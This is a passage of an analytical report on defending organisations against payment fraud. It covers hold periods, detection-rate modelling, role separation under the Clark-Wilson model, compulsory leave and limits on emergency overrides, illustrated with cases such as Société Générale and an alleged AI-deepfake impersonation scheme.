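The average time until someone notices is 1/λ. If that is 12 hours, a 24-hour delay is twice the average, and the chance that the fraudulent payment goes through is e^(−2), or about 14%. This assumes that whoever notices the fraud cancels the payment, and that the cancellation reaches the bank in time.

If nobody outside the deceived group looks, λ is zero, the fraud always goes undetected, and the company loses the same €480,000 a day later.

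Only the product of λ and T matters, so doubling the number of independent people who look is as good as doubling the delay. If one person takes 12 hours on average to notice, a fraudulent request has a 14% chance of surviving a 24-hour delay. Adding a second such person cuts that to about 2%. Notifying one more person usually causes much less trouble than making every genuine supplier wait another day. But the two people must be independent in the same sense as two approvers. If both notices go to mailboxes that the criminal controls, neither person will see one.

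The constant rate is unrealistic because people sleep and go home. Suppose outsiders work eight hours a day and take an average of 12 working hours to notice a fraud. A 24-hour hold midweek contains eight working hours, so about 51% of frauds would still be unnoticed when it ended. A hold from five o'clock on Friday to nine o'clock on Monday lasts 64 hours but contains no working hours, so no frauds would be noticed unless someone read the notices at the weekend. Criminals already favour Friday afternoons. A bank should therefore count only the hours when the people it notifies are at work.

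Some frauds would also fool the outsiders. If a fake lawyer has deceived the chief executive, she will be pleased when the bank notifies her that the payment is on its way. Suppose 30% of frauds are like this and outsiders notice the rest after 12 hours on average. About 39% of all frauds then survive a 24-hour delay, and 31% survive 48 hours. No delay can bring the figure below 30%, so the company still needs a cap on what it can lose.

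### How long people take to notice

An average of 12 hours is probably optimistic. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) gives figures from a real fraud-detection system for how long after the first fraud on a card someone blocked it. About 1% of the cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, though the large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. The model with a 12-hour average would predict 8% within an hour and 86% within a day.

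An average of about 2.8 days fits the card figures much better. With that average, 1.5% of cases would be noticed in the first hour, 30% in the first day and 92% in the first week. Companies may notice sooner than cardholders if the bank notifies the right people about each payment, or later if the payment looks like an ordinary invoice.

Kroll's *The Industrialized Fraud Hiding in Plain Sight* describes a BEC case at Surfside Beach in which criminals used look-alike domains to insert themselves into a conversation between two parties, and neither party realised for 45 days. We can't infer an average from one case, but it is a useful extreme. The table gives the share of frauds that would survive delays of different lengths.

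| Average time until an outsider notices | 30-minute delay | 24-hour delay | Four-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 96% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 2.8 days | 99% | 70% | 24% |
| 45 days | over 99.9% | 98% | 91% |
| Nobody looks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even four days would rarely be enough against a fraud like the one at Surfside Beach. Shortening the 45 days would be more effective, and a call to the real supplier could do that.

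The outsider best placed to notice a fraud may know nothing about the company. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had the account frozen. The following month a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank knew about the freeze, so it asked the bank in Oregon to confirm the payment instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the Oregon bank recalled the wire. The city's staff could not have learned about the freeze from the invoice, even if they had studied it for a week.

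### Does the pressure wear off?

Officials favour delays partly because they expect victims to use the time to recognise the fraud. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* reports that when the UK government announced new rules on delaying payments in March 2024, a Treasury minister said banks would have time to "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent". The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* recommends slowing down risky payments so that customers can reconsider whether an offer is too good to be true. In APP (authorised push payment) fraud, the victim is tricked into sending the money. Both sources give reasons to expect delays to help, but neither measures whether they do.

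There is some experimental evidence that hurry makes people easier to fool. In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) asked 224 people to judge whether emails were legitimate, and those who had to answer more quickly made more mistakes. But the participants were judging the emails for the first time. A clerk who has already approved a payment may spend the extra day finding reasons to defend that decision.

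The criminal can also use the delay. A fake lawyer who learns that the bank has held the payment will ring back with an explanation, and perhaps a warning that bank staff always raise such concerns. Arup's employee kept making transfers for up to a week, and one Medidata manager approved a second payment two days after the first.

Long frauds are worse still. According to the *APP Fraud report 2025*, from a UK parliamentary group, victims of romance scams make ten payments on average before they or their bank realise what is happening, twice as many as five years earlier. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know they were being cheated. The agents' calls alerted people who had not noticed the fraud despite having had time to. They stopped one victim from selling her house to invest $500,000, and the FBI estimates that they saved victims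 about $226 million in total.

A delay is therefore likely to help a rushed clerk more than one who has come to trust the criminal. Persuasion by an AI system may also outlast any practical waiting period. A company is safer planning the delay around what other people can find out and treating the clerk's second thoughts as a bonus.

### Getting money back after it has gone

Without a hold, whoever discovers a fraud has to recover the money from someone else's bank. American victims can report the transfer to the FBI, whose recovery team asks the receiving bank to freeze what is left. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents in which criminals tried to steal about $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a figure of 61% for transfers within the United States. Subtracting those transfers from the total leaves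 about 52% for international ones.

The rate was higher in the 2021 fiscal year, at 74%, according to FBI testimony cited by the accounting firm Schneider Downs. The drop does not necessarily mean that banks have become slower, because the kinds of fraud have changed. The FBI reports more account takeovers in 2025, which can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks.

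Victims get back only part of the frozen money, at least at first. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, runs a programme with foreign governments to retrieve stolen funds. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), victims reported $362.6 million to the programme that year, foreign partners froze $182.2 million, and victims got back $95.5 million. That is about 26% of the amount reported, though more may follow.

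These rates also describe the more hopeful cases, in which somebody noticed the fraud and reported it with enough detail for the authorities to act, so they can't be applied to BEC losses as a whole.

FinCEN (2026) advises that it is most likely to stop or recover a wire transfer reported to law enforcement within 72 hours. ETAC's *Business Email Compromise Report* gives a window that is often 24 hours or less, because criminals move the money as fast as they can. If companies noticed fraud as slowly as in the card data, 70% of cases would still be undiscovered after 24 hours.

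The distance between the banks matters too. *Empirical Analysis of Losses from Business-Email Compromise*, by Simpson and Moore, covers 7,925 BEC thefts and attempted thefts reported to the FBI during nine months of 2017. Victims lost money in 77% of cases when the receiving bank was in another country, compared with 56% when it was in the same country. Distance doesn't fully explain the losses, however, because criminals succeeded more often when both banks were in the same US state (62%) than when they were in different states (55%).

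Instant payments leave even less time. Brazil's Pix system completes transfers in seconds, and the paying bank can't reverse them. In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) describe a case from the Brazilian central bank's training material. Criminals moved R$863,000 from five victims through four sets of transfers in under five hours, and the first accounts passed the money on within two to four minutes. In 2025 the official recovery process returned only 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims. For over half of the value in those claims, the account no longer held enough money.

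Brazil has since tried to speed up recovery. In February 2026 it began requiring the receiving bank to block disputed funds as soon as the bank is notified, instead of after an analysis. In May the central bank began extending the blocks to accounts further along the chain of transfers. The published statistics did not yet cover this extension when Zeimarani and colleagues wrote in September.

A hold avoids most of these difficulties because the payer's bank still has the money. An outsider who notices on the second day of a three-day hold can save the full amount without involving a foreign bank.

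### Payment holds in Britain, Brazil and Singapore

Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a suspicious outgoing payment for up to four business days. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the conditions. By the end of the business day after it receives the instruction, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It may use the delay only to contact the payer or relevant third parties, such as the police or the receiving bank, and it must pay as soon as it establishes that it should.

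This is weaker than a mandatory delay because the bank has to suspect the payment first. It can't delay a payment just for being unusual, and a forgery that raises no suspicion goes through at the normal speed. The bank is also likely to ring the payer, who believes the criminal's story. Banks and other respondents told the FCA that a customer whose payment is refused might send it through another provider.

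The UK rule would also have missed many of the BEC cases. It covers only sterling payments within the UK, but the nine companies in the SEC's report sent their money abroad. Companies larger than a micro-enterprise can also agree with their bank to opt out of the rule.

Nobody appears to have measured how much fraud the UK holds have prevented. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of APP fraud sent over the UK's main instant payment system was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023. But it evaluated two other policies, mainly a requirement that banks reimburse victims, which took effect three weeks before the power to hold payments. It attributes at least part of the fall to reimbursement. Having to reimburse victims may also have given banks more reason to hold payments, which would make the two effects hard to separate.

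Even the direction of the trend depends on how cases are counted. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It counts cases when banks close them, while Frontier Economics counts them by the date the victim paid, so it may miss recent romance and investment scams that victims haven't yet discovered.

The Treasury had asked beforehand for any analysis of how the length of a delay affects the amount of fraud prevented, and whether some kinds of scam would respond more than others, as quoted in UK Finance's *Roundtable UKF paper on risk based approach to sending payments*. In *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment RPC opinion* (2024), the Regulatory Policy Committee, the government's independent reviewer, accepted the case for the rule but thought its plan for monitoring and evaluation could be stronger. The FCA has said it will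 collect data from firms and later consult on a permanent monitoring system.

Brazilian banks have much less time, since they can hold a suspicious Pix payment for only 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In Zeimarani and colleagues' simulator, a held payment goes through if no analyst has decided by then. With one fixed rule for raising alerts, 52% of the alerts expired before anyone dealt with them. Scheduling the analysts for the hours when most alerts arrived cut this to 2% without adding working hours. These results are simulated, but they show how a bank can hold payments without anyone reviewing half of them. Criminals who can trigger enough false alerts may be able to keep the analysts busy until the real fraud goes through.

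Brazil also limits transfers at night, when few people are awake. Between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., individuals can transfer no more than R$1,000, even if nobody suspects a problem, unless they have raised the limit themselves.

Singapore has used such a delay for access to accounts. In January 2022, after a wave of phishing, its financial regulator and banking association announced that banks would wait at least 12 hours before activating a new digital security token on a phone. Banks would also notify customers at their existing phone number or email address when someone asked to change it. A thief who has stolen a password therefore has to wait, which gives the real customer a chance to find out. The delay helps much less when the real customer is the one making the payment. The measures were part of a larger package, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of the 12 hours.

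### Time locks on cryptocurrency

On a blockchain, a time lock is code that makes an approved action wait before it takes effect. Everyone can see the pending action during the wait, so a very large number of outsiders could notice a problem. If the action is a transfer, no bank can reverse it afterwards.

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, had no such delay when thieves took about $280 million from it on 1 April 2026. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026) reports Drift's statement that the attacker had rapidly taken over its security council's administrative powers. BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, explains that any two of the council's five signers could authorise administrative changes with immediate effect. According to QuillAudits, another security firm, Drift had adopted this arrangement five days before the theft. It isn't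 clear whether the earlier arrangement included a delay.

The attacker used a Solana feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction from expiring, so a signature obtained on one day can take effect on another. The time between approval and execution gives no protection in such a case, because outsiders may not know that the approval exists. With a time lock, the delay would have started when the council's approval appeared on the public ledger. QuillAudits, which sells monitoring, argues that monitoring would have caught the warning signs. The general point is sound, because the delay would have helped only if someone had been watching and had the power to cancel the transaction.

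A waiting period gave people time to respond to an older theft. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, into an offshoot of the fund. The program's rules prevented anyone from withdrawing money from the offshoot for several weeks. Ethereum's developers and users noticed the theft almost at once and spent the time arguing about what to do. In July most of them adopted a software change that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it.

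The DAO's waiting period worked because thousands of people had a reason to look. But nobody had built in a way to cancel, so stopping the theft meant rewriting the record of who owned what. A minority refused to accept the change, and their version of the blockchain became a separate currency. A company that sets up a delay should decide beforehand who can cancel and make sure they can do it in minutes.

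### Setting the clock

The bank should start the waiting period only when the payment details are final and the notices have gone out, and restart it if anyone changes the account number or the amount. Otherwise a criminal could submit a harmless payment, wait 23 hours and then edit it. Each notice should include a way to cancel that doesn't rely on the company's email. One person should be enough to cancel, but no one person should be able to shorten the wait, even when a genuine payment is urgent.

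As with second checks, the notices need to be few enough for people to read. In the office with 10,000 payments a year, delaying every payment would send the finance director about 40 notices a day, while delaying only the 300 payments to new or changed accounts would send roughly one a day.

The company can then measure λ instead of guessing it. It can let some of the false payment requests it uses to test its approvers enter the waiting period, and record how long each one lasts before someone cancels it. This also tests the people who receive the notices. To let no more than 5% of noticeable frauds through, the delay has to be about three times the average time to cancellation (since e^(−3) ≈ 0.05). If outsiders take 12 hours on average, the delay has to be a day and a half. If they take 2.8 days, it has to be more than eight days, and the company would do better to find people who notice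 sooner.

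## Role separation: dividing the steps of an action

Medidata's two approvers each looked at the payment on the bank's system and approved it because of the same email. Role separation would have given them different jobs. One might have confirmed with the board that the company was making an acquisition, while the other found out who owned the receiving account. The forged email would have been little use for either task.

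Unlike dual control, in which two people do the same job, role separation gives each person a different part of an action, such as a payment, and each may use information that the others don't have. Each person also has fewer powers, so a criminal who completely wins over one of them still can't finish the action. The drawback is that nobody sees the whole payment, and everyone can assume that a colleague has checked the part that matters.

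### One payment in five steps

Suppose a company owes a supplier €60,000 for machine parts. An employee in purchasing requests the payment and attaches the order. A manager approves it after confirming with the warehouse that the parts arrived. A payments clerk executes it, using account details from a supplier file that the clerk can't edit. A bookkeeper records it in the ledger. At the end of the month, someone who did none of this reconciles the ledger by comparing it with the bank's statement and following up any differences.

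| Step | What one deceived person can cause | What that person cannot cause |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A false invoice goes forward with a colleague's name on it | Approval or payment |
| Approval | A false request gets approved, if someone has made one | A payment without a request, or a change of account |
| Execution | A genuine payment is late, or an approved one leaves too early | A payment that nobody approved, or a change of account |
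| Recording | A payment appears in the ledger under a misleading heading | Any movement of money |
| Reconciliation | A suspicious difference goes unexplained | Any movement of money, or a change to the ledger |

This assumes that the payment system enforces the division and that the manager asks the warehouse. If the manager approves whatever purchasing requests, the approval adds no information, and a criminal needs to deceive only the person in purchasing.

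The table leaves out whoever maintains the supplier file, and that person can do the most damage. If a criminal posing as the supplier persuades them to enter a new account number, the €60,000 goes to the criminal even if everyone else does their job correctly. So a change to the file needs its own separate steps, including a callback to the supplier.

Recording and reconciliation happen after the money has left, so they can't prevent the first fraudulent payment. They can limit how long a fraud lasts, but only if the reconciler compares the ledger with a record that would reveal it. At the company that paid eight of a supplier's invoices to criminals, the ledger and the bank statement would probably have agreed, because both recorded eight payments for that supplier. The supplier's own accounts would have shown eight unpaid invoices. A reconciler who asked the supplier each month what it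 was owed, using contact details already on file, could have stopped the fraud after the first payment or two.

Without separation, a fraud can last much longer. In *Former Financial Director for Multinational Consulting Company Indicted*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York announces charges against a finance director for allegedly stealing more than $8.2 million over a decade. Prosecutors allege that he hid the thefts by doctoring the accounting records. If they are right, the same person could take the money and alter the records that would have shown it was missing.

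### The Clark-Wilson model

Accountants divided duties long before computers existed. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned the practice into rules a computer system could follow. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, they argued that military security was mainly about keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. The paper prompted a three-day workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

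Clark and Wilson's model separates the data a company relies on, such as its ledger and supplier file, from everything else, such as incoming email. Only permitted procedures may change the protected data, so nobody can open the ledger and type in a new balance. Recording the €60,000 payment requires running a procedure that lowers the bank balance and the debt to the supplier by the same amount, so the books still balance. Each procedure also writes what it did to a log that people can add to but not alter.

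The system then keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data. Each entry has the form

(user, procedure, data).

One entry might allow a clerk, Lena, to run "enter payment" on the payment queue, and another might allow Tom to run "release payment" on it. Someone has to certify that the list as a whole keeps the steps apart, for example that Lena has no entry for "release payment", because the computer can enforce the list but can't judge whether it divides the work sensibly. The computer also has to authenticate Lena and Tom when they log in.

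Finally, whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. If Tom could do both, he could add a line to "release payment" that sends every tenth payment to his own account, certify the new version and run it. Under Clark and Wilson's rule, he needs someone else to run it, and that person might notice.

The rule protects better against a dishonest certifier than against a deceived one. If a criminal tricks the certifier into accepting a harmful procedure, honest employees will run it without knowing it is harmful. Something similar happened at Bybit, where the signers used an approval page that thieves had altered. A company should therefore apply dual control to certification too.

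Clark and Wilson also require any procedure that accepts information from outside to turn it into valid data or reject it, and the company must certify that the procedure does so for any possible input. This rule resembles the safety goal L(m) ≤ B, which must also hold for every possible message, but the rule protects the company's records instead of limiting its losses. For example, if a procedure that reads emailed invoices can only create requests that wait for approval, the worst any email could do is create an unwanted request.

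"Valid" here means only that the record is internally consistent. If the clerk at the beginning of the story pays €480,000 to the fake lawyer, the right people may have run the right procedures and the ledger will balance, even though there is no acquisition.

For that reason Clark and Wilson relied on role separation to keep the records true. Their example is a purchase with four steps: authorising the order, recording that the goods arrived, recording that the invoice arrived, and authorising payment. One person who does all four can pay an invented company for goods that never come, and the books will balance. If a different person does each step, the one in the warehouse has to see real goods before recording their arrival, unless some of the four conspire. *Commercial Security* also connects the model to the physical world, explaining that a company can count its stock and money and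 compare them with its records.

A confidential acquisition gives an approver nothing to count, but the company could create a record to check payments against, such as a list of planned deals that its legal department keeps and the payment office can't edit. An approver who found no matching deal on the list would refuse the payment, however convincing the lawyer was.

### Fixed and per-transaction separation

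Suppose six people work in the payment office, and each payment needs one person to enter it and another to release it. Under fixed separation, Lena and two others can only enter payments, while Tom and two others can only release them. Lena can never release a payment, even if someone else entered it.

Under per-transaction separation, all six can do either job, but never both on the same payment. On Monday Lena enters a payment for paper and Tom releases it. On Tuesday Tom enters the electricity bill and Lena releases it. The system has to record who did what to each payment, whereas a fixed rule needs only a list of names. Computer scientists call the per-transaction kind dynamic separation of duty and the fixed kind static.

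The per-transaction rule is more practical. It needs only two employees, and if all three people who release payments are sick, the others can take over. But a thief could make a payment with the stolen logins of any two employees, which gives 15 possible pairs. Under the fixed rule, only the 9 pairs with one person from each group would work. The fixed rule's advantage is smaller against a criminal who has read the company's email and knows whose logins to steal.

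People who rotate through every job also tend to see the same screens and learn the same habits, so per-transaction separation can turn into ordinary dual control. Fixed roles make it easier to give people different information. Someone who only maintains supplier records may come to recognize the voices of the suppliers' accounts staff.

A per-transaction rule can also miss a dangerous combination of steps across two transactions. Suppose Lena updates a supplier's bank details on Monday. On Tuesday, Tom enters a genuine payment to that supplier and Lena releases it. She has done only one step of each transaction, so the system flags no violation, but she has both chosen the account and sent the money. If a criminal posing as the supplier gave her the new account number, nobody else would notice unless Tom happened to know the old one.

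A company can combine the two kinds. It can have a fixed rule that nobody who edits supplier records may enter or release payments, and let everyone else share the remaining work under a per-transaction rule. Even a firm with three office staff could do this. One person would maintain the supplier records, the other two would each enter payments and release the ones the other entered, and the owner or an outside accountant would do the reconciliation.

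### A wire stopped in New York and one lost in Rhode Island

In the case Woollacott reported, a recent US indictment alleges that criminals used AI to impersonate chief executives and lawyers. It describes a payment that stopped after it had left the deceived employee's control. None of what follows has been proved in court.

Prosecutors in New York announced charges of wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit on 5 November 2026. They allege that the group took more than $129 million. Kapko (2026), in *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*, reports that the group allegedly targeted thousands of victims between July 2024 and February 2026, choosing employees with enough authority to approve large wire transfers. Police arrested the three men in Spain and Britain between June and September,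 and all three are awaiting extradition. Sheetrit's lawyers told Kapko that he had no involvement.

The group impersonated an executive and then a lawyer, a familiar approach. According to the indictment, the scheme typically began with a message from an electronic signature service, in which the "chief executive" asked the employee to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The group then used AI to imitate the executive's voice, and sometimes face, on a call.

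*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which prosecutors say Soall kept for calls in which he posed as the lawyer. If an employee asked which colleagues knew about the deal, the scripted reply began "XYZ said you'd probably ask if anyone else had been NDA'd", with XYZ standing for the chief executive, and went on to say that nobody had yet. An employee who heard this would have found it awkward to consult a colleague. This is a good reason not to let the deceived employee decide whether anyone else reviews the payment.

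On 8 October 2024, an employee at a New York investment bank received one of these messages, believed it and authorised a wire of about $2.85 million. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the bank's operations department stopped the payment at the last moment. About a month later, prosecutors say, a bank in Rhode Island lost money to the same approach. *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (ABC News, 2026) puts the alleged loss at $2,684,580.

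Reports conflict on whether the New York bank lost money. Kapko lists it among the victims that did, but Edelson and Brinsa both report that the wire never left, and ABC News omits it from a list of losses from the indictment. The bank therefore probably kept its money.

Role separation may explain why the back office stopped the wire, but the indictment doesn't explain the decision and mentions the back office in only half a sentence, as Brinsa notes. The operations staff had not signed the agreement, spoken to the chief executive or met the lawyer, so they had no story to believe. They also had the power to stop a wire that someone with proper authority had approved. But they may have stopped it because the receiving account was new, someone called the real chief executive, or another bank sent a warning.

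It is also unclear what the Rhode Island bank did differently. A bank almost certainly has a back office, so its staff may have examined the wire transfer and allowed it to go through. Two cases can't establish that role separation had an effect, especially when prosecutors chose them from a scheme with thousands of alleged targets.

The New York bank illustrates how role separation is supposed to work. The alleged criminals focused all their effort on an employee who could approve the payment, but this was not enough to get it sent.

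### Forged answers at Société Générale

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced a loss of €4.9 billion on trades by one employee, Jérôme Kerviel. He had bet about €50 billion on European share indices without authorisation. The bank did separate its roles. Traders made the trades, while other departments recorded them, confirmed them with the other party and monitored the risk. Kerviel had worked in one of those departments before he became a trader, so he knew what his former colleagues would check and when.

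He hid his bets by entering fictitious trades that appeared to offset them, so the bank's systems showed little overall risk. He often canceled a fictitious trade before anyone had to confirm it with the supposed other party, and replaced it with a new one.

The bank's internal investigation, published in May 2008, counted more than 70 alerts about Kerviel's trading over roughly a year and a half. Control staff generally followed their procedures and asked him for an explanation. He would call the trade a mistake and correct it, or give a technical reason that they didn't fully understand. Several times he supported his story with forged emails, some of which appeared to confirm trades that did not exist. The investigation found that staff rarely went further, even when his answers were implausible.

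The derivatives exchange Eurex had the same trouble when it wrote to the bank in November 2007 with questions about Kerviel's trading. The bank's compliance staff replied with explanations that came from him.

Control staff kept taking their questions about the alerts to Kerviel himself, so the more than 70 alerts were nothing like independent chances to catch him. If each had carried an independent 5% chance of exposing the fraud, he would have had only about a 3% chance of getting past 70 of them (0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 0.03). The fraud came to light in January 2008, when the bank contacted the institution that Kerviel had named as the other party to some large trades and found that it did not recognise them.

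Separation fails when a checker's evidence comes from the person being checked. The control staff at Société Générale had separate jobs, managers and computer access, but they relied on the trader, Kerviel, for the facts. The remedy was an out-of-band check, in which staff asked the other party directly instead of going through him.

An honest person can supply false evidence if someone has deceived them. If the operations staff in New York had asked the employee about the wire, the employee would have sincerely described a confidential acquisition, perhaps offering a signed agreement and a lawyer's telephone number. An office can test each of its checks by asking whether the requester, or anyone deceiving the requester, could have produced the evidence it relies on. An invoice that the requester attached fails this test, while a delivery record that the warehouse sent directly to the approver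 passes.

Kerviel has always said that his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it while he made money. A French court convicted him in 2010 of breach of trust, forgery and unauthorised use of the bank's computers. In 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed the bank from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of the bank's own failings. If his superiors did tolerate his trading, better evidence would have helped only if the control staff could also stop it without the superiors' consent.

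### Missing controls and compulsory leave

Kerviel told investigators that he had taken only four days off in 2007, and that a trader who takes no holiday doesn't want to leave his positions to somebody else. He had to keep replacing his fictitious trades, so a colleague who took over for two weeks might well have discovered them.

Some employers therefore make leave compulsory. An employee must be away for an unbroken period, often two weeks, while someone else does the job. This divides the role over time, so that a second person sees the work firsthand. It could also interrupt a fraud against an honest employee. At the company that made 14 wire payments to criminals over several weeks, a stand-in would have handled the next request without having come to trust the sender. This works only if the stand-in does the whole job and the absent employee can't log in.

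The largest collection of data on such controls comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigators named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases and the override of existing controls in another 19%. They made these judgements after the fraud, when it is easy to see which control would have helped.

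ACFE puts compulsory leave in one category with job rotation, in which employees periodically swap jobs. Only 27% of the organisations had either.

| | With job rotation or compulsory leave | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $65,000 | $128,000 |
| Median time before detection | 8 months | 12 months |

Organisations with compulsory leave had much lower losses, but the leave may not explain all of the difference, because these organisations probably take other precautions too. All 18 controls that ACFE studied were associated with lower median losses, including employee support programmes, where the median was 36% lower. Supporting staff in difficulty may remove some people's motive to steal, but a difference that large suggests that the figures partly reflect well-run organisations in general. The same could be true of compulsory leave.

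Organisation size is a less likely explanation. Larger organisations were more likely to have job rotation or compulsory leave (32% of those with at least 100 employees, compared with 8% of smaller ones). But the median loss ranged only from $100,000 to $126,000 across ACFE's four size groups, so size alone could hardly explain a loss half as large.

The sample also includes only organisations that suffered a fraud, so it leaves out any employers whose compulsory leave deterred employees from stealing at all. The figures concern insiders, not forged messages from outside. A stand-in can discover an insider's theft because the employee has to keep hiding it, but many BEC frauds are over in a day.

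ACFE's figures also fit Clark and Wilson's warning about conspiracy. The median loss was $55,000 when one person committed the fraud and $324,000 when three or more did. A group may defeat controls that would stop one person acting alone, though larger thefts may also need more people.

Leave also creates a risk. Journal of Accountancy's *Lessons in internal control lapses from major fraud cases* warns that fraudsters watch for absences, such as a finance chief's holiday, because someone else is then signing the cheques and the usual controls may be looser. If the person who enters payments also releases them while a colleague is away for two weeks, the company has given one employee both powers in order to check on another. The stand-in should therefore come from outside the group that handles those payments, and the temporary access should expire on the day the colleague returns.

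## Urgent requests, stop orders and changes to the rules

Eventually, an office will have to make a payment within the hour while the only person who can release it is on a plane. Many organisations prepare for such emergencies by letting staff skip the second approval or the waiting period. But if staff can do this whenever someone claims an emergency, a criminal can avoid these safeguards by making the same claim.

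Technology companies in the United States face this problem with emergency data requests, which let police obtain a customer's details immediately, without the usual review. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warns that criminals send fake requests from hijacked government email accounts. In December 2023, criminals told a company that someone would suffer greatly or die unless it handed over the information immediately. PayPal refused a fake request about a child-trafficking investigation, even though the request included a case number and a legal code.

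The FBI advises reviewers who become suspicious to contact both the sender and the authority behind the request. Contacting the authority through a separate channel is more useful, but a reviewer who believes a child is in danger may not want to take the time. Limiting what a false emergency can achieve is safer than relying on staff to recognise one.

### Keeping emergency powers small

American pharmacists normally need a signed prescription before they dispense drugs such as morphine, but in an emergency a doctor can authorise them by telephone. The legal definition, in CustomsMobile's *Definition of emergency situation*, lets the doctor decide whether there is an emergency, so the pharmacist has to rely on a claim that is hard to check.

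The regulation, reproduced in Lexaris' *21 CFR Part 1306*, limits the supply to what the patient needs during the emergency. A pharmacist who doesn't know the doctor must make a reasonable effort to confirm who is calling, for example by calling back on the number listed in the telephone directory. The doctor then has seven days to send a written prescription. If none arrives, the pharmacist must notify the Drug Enforcement Administration.

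Someone who impersonates a doctor can still get drugs this way, but only a limited amount, and the fraud should come to light soon afterwards, when no prescription arrives. The limit is rather loose, because the amount a patient needs depends partly on what the caller says. A separate, stricter rule on emergency treatment for people dependent on narcotics allows a three-day supply and forbids renewal. The identity check also has a gap, since the pharmacist may not call back if the caller convincingly imitates a doctor the pharmacist knows.

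A payment office could allow emergency payments on one person's approval, up to a total of €20,000 a month. A criminal who faked emergencies could then steal at most that amount each month this way. The office could also restrict these payments to accounts it has already verified, such as those of its plumber and computer repair firm, since emergencies seldom require paying someone new. The fake lawyer's account would not be on the list, so one person could not approve an emergency payment to it.

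The same regulation allows a similar arrangement for ambulance crews, who can give controlled drugs under standing orders that a medical director has issued beforehand. The director can decide without time pressure what the crew may do, and a caller can't expand those powers during the emergency. Some genuine emergencies will fall outside any such list and will have to wait for two people.

Many urgent exceptions arise only because an approver can't be found. *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a feature that sends approvers a test request to see who responds. AWS recommends running the test every 90 days. An office that replaces unresponsive approvers before an urgent request arrives will have fewer reasons to bypass approval.

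### Emergency access with a review afterwards

Hospitals often let staff override the normal limits on who can open a patient's record. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes this "break-the-glass" access, in which a clinician must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it later. That is a sensible trade-off when a doctor needs to know an unconscious patient's allergies. A system can also alert the patient's regular doctor and the privacy office immediately.

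The review works only if overrides are rare. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital where staff used overrides too often for these to count as exceptions. The log was too large, and the recorded reasons too uninformative, for anyone to feasibly audit it for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian figures in which staff had used self-authorisation to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had done so. Reviewing one access to each of those 50,000 records, at five minutes each, would take more than 4,000 hours.

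Rostad and Edsberg suggest using the more informative reasons to identify the access that staff regularly need, so that the hospital can provide it without an override. This would also leave fewer overrides to review.

Even a thorough review mainly deters people who expect to be identified. A nurse who looks up a neighbour's records may lose her job, but a thief using her login doesn't face that risk. A review also can't reverse a wire transfer, so payment alerts have to reach someone who can cancel the transfer before the money leaves. Otherwise, the office needs a cap on payments as well.

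Emergency access should also end by itself. One safeguard in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is to disable emergency accounts automatically after a set period, so they don't stay open until an administrator remembers to close them.

### Protecting staff who hold a genuine request

A clerk may fear being blamed for delaying an acquisition if the chief executive's request turns out to be real. US rules for offshore oil and gas operations address a similar fear. *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, in the eCFR, requires operators to give all personnel the authority, "without fear of reprisal", to stop work or decline a task when there is imminent danger.

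A company could promise its clerks the same protection for holding a payment, even if the request turns out to be genuine and the delay costs money. Staff will probably judge the promise by what happens to the first colleague who relies on it, so the chief executive should thank that person publicly. A hold that the bank enforces and nobody in the office can waive is better still, because the clerk then has no decision to defend.

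### One person to stop, two to start

Many factory machines have a red emergency-stop button that anyone nearby can press without giving a name or a reason. After releasing the button, someone has to restart the machine as a separate step.

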